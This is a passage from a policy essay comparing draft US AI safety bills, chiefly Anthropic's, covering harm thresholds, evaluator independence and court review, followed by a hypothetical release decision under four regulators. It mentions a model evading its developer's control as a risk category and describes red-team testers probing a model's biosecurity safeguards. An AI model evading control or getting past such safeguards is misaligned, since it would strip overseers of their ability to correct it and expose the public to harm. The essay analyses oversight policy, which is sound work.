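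The draft would let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. It is the only one of the four proposals that directly addresses AI systems that improve themselves. It also carries the greatest risk of a harmful rule. A limit tied to a poor measure of capability could stop harmless work while letting something dangerous through, so the people setting it would need to be highly skilled.

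The new experts may not be in place soon. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if the president signed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. But the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. For a year and a half, the government would have strong powers and few new experts to guide their use, raising the risk that it fails to act or issues a badly aimed order. Congress could reduce this risk by paying for the evaluators as soon as the bill passes and phasing in the other duties as the evaluators arrive.

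Anthropic's draft sets a much higher bar for government action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

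Paying evaluators the same fee for good and bad results is a weak safeguard by itself, because everyone may still know that a critical evaluator will not get next year's contract. Gujarat's reformers had to assign the auditors as well as guarantee their fees.

The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft matters even more. If evaluators found a company's evidence too poor to rule out a catastrophe, much as METR did with Anthropic's risk report, a regulator under MONITOR could withhold approval until the evidence improved. Under Anthropic's draft, that finding would probably not be enough to persuade a judge, because uncertainty about a danger does not show that it is imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

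There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, because a court would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits Anthropic for a test that courts can enforce but questions whether a regulated company should write it. Congress could keep the protection of a court and still shift the burden of proof to the company. The regulator could hold a release for a few weeks, after which the company would have to show a court that its evidence was adequate.

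Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the company's draft AI safety bill put ideas it had promoted for months into legislative language, and that the draft did not include everything it would like to see in law (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc (2026)) reports that the company promised to rewrite part of the draft after safety advocates objected, including wording that would have overridden some state laws. The draft is not evidence of capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, since no policy has changed. But Anthropic wrote it for congressional offices that had asked what its ideas would look like as a bill, and offices with more technical staff of their own would have less need to ask a company for that.

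### One release decision under four regulators

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in three weeks. Its 300-page safety report concludes that the model would give little help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. The company's testers spent ten hours trying to get past the safeguards and failed. A skilled team would succeed in forty hours, and the safeguards need six more weeks of work. A rival will release a similar model next month.

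Nobody at a weak regulator can tell whether ten hours is enough. Officials confirm that the report has every required chapter, and the model goes on sale. If a newspaper then publishes a frightening story, the same officials might ban every model that answers questions about biology. Vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool, and the flawed safeguards would remain in the company's other products. An agency that lacks expertise can thus go from deferring to the company to imposing a harmful rule within a month, depending on who pressured it most recently.

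An expert regulator without power gets the model because the company agrees to share it. The regulator's testers find an attack in the second week, and the company blocks it within a day. The testers explain that similar attacks will keep working until the company rebuilds the safeguards, but a rival is close behind and the company declines to wait. The testers can warn the public if their superiors let them, although a detailed warning would help attackers. Their work has made the model somewhat safer but has not prevented its release.

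In another case, the regulator can stop the release, but a former employee of the company leads the tests. This person helped build an earlier version of the safeguards and knows where to look, so the team may find the flaw in a day. But the leader also remembers ten hours as the normal length of a test and may never think to try forty. If the team stops early, the office approves the model, even if everyone acted honestly. The public will trust this approval more than the weak regulator's because experts gave it, so the mistake may last longer.

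At a regulator with expertise, power and independence, the same former employee would brief the team on how the safeguards work, but colleagues with no ties to the company would decide what to test and for how long. They would find the flaw and hold the release until the safeguards passed a second test. The company could appeal to a court, which would hear the case within days. The regulator would also have to apply the same test to the rival, or it would only change which company releases the dangerous model. A developer abroad could still release a dangerous model, and a national regulator can do little beyond restricting sales in its own country.

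Even this regulator can make an expensive mistake by delaying a safe model. If the safeguards had been sound, the weak office would have approved the model at once and been right by luck. The stronger office would have spent forty hours on tests and might then have asked for more, since officials take the blame for a disaster but rarely for a delay. Skilled testers can at least say what another week of tests would be likely to find. If they can't point to anything significant, the office should approve the model.
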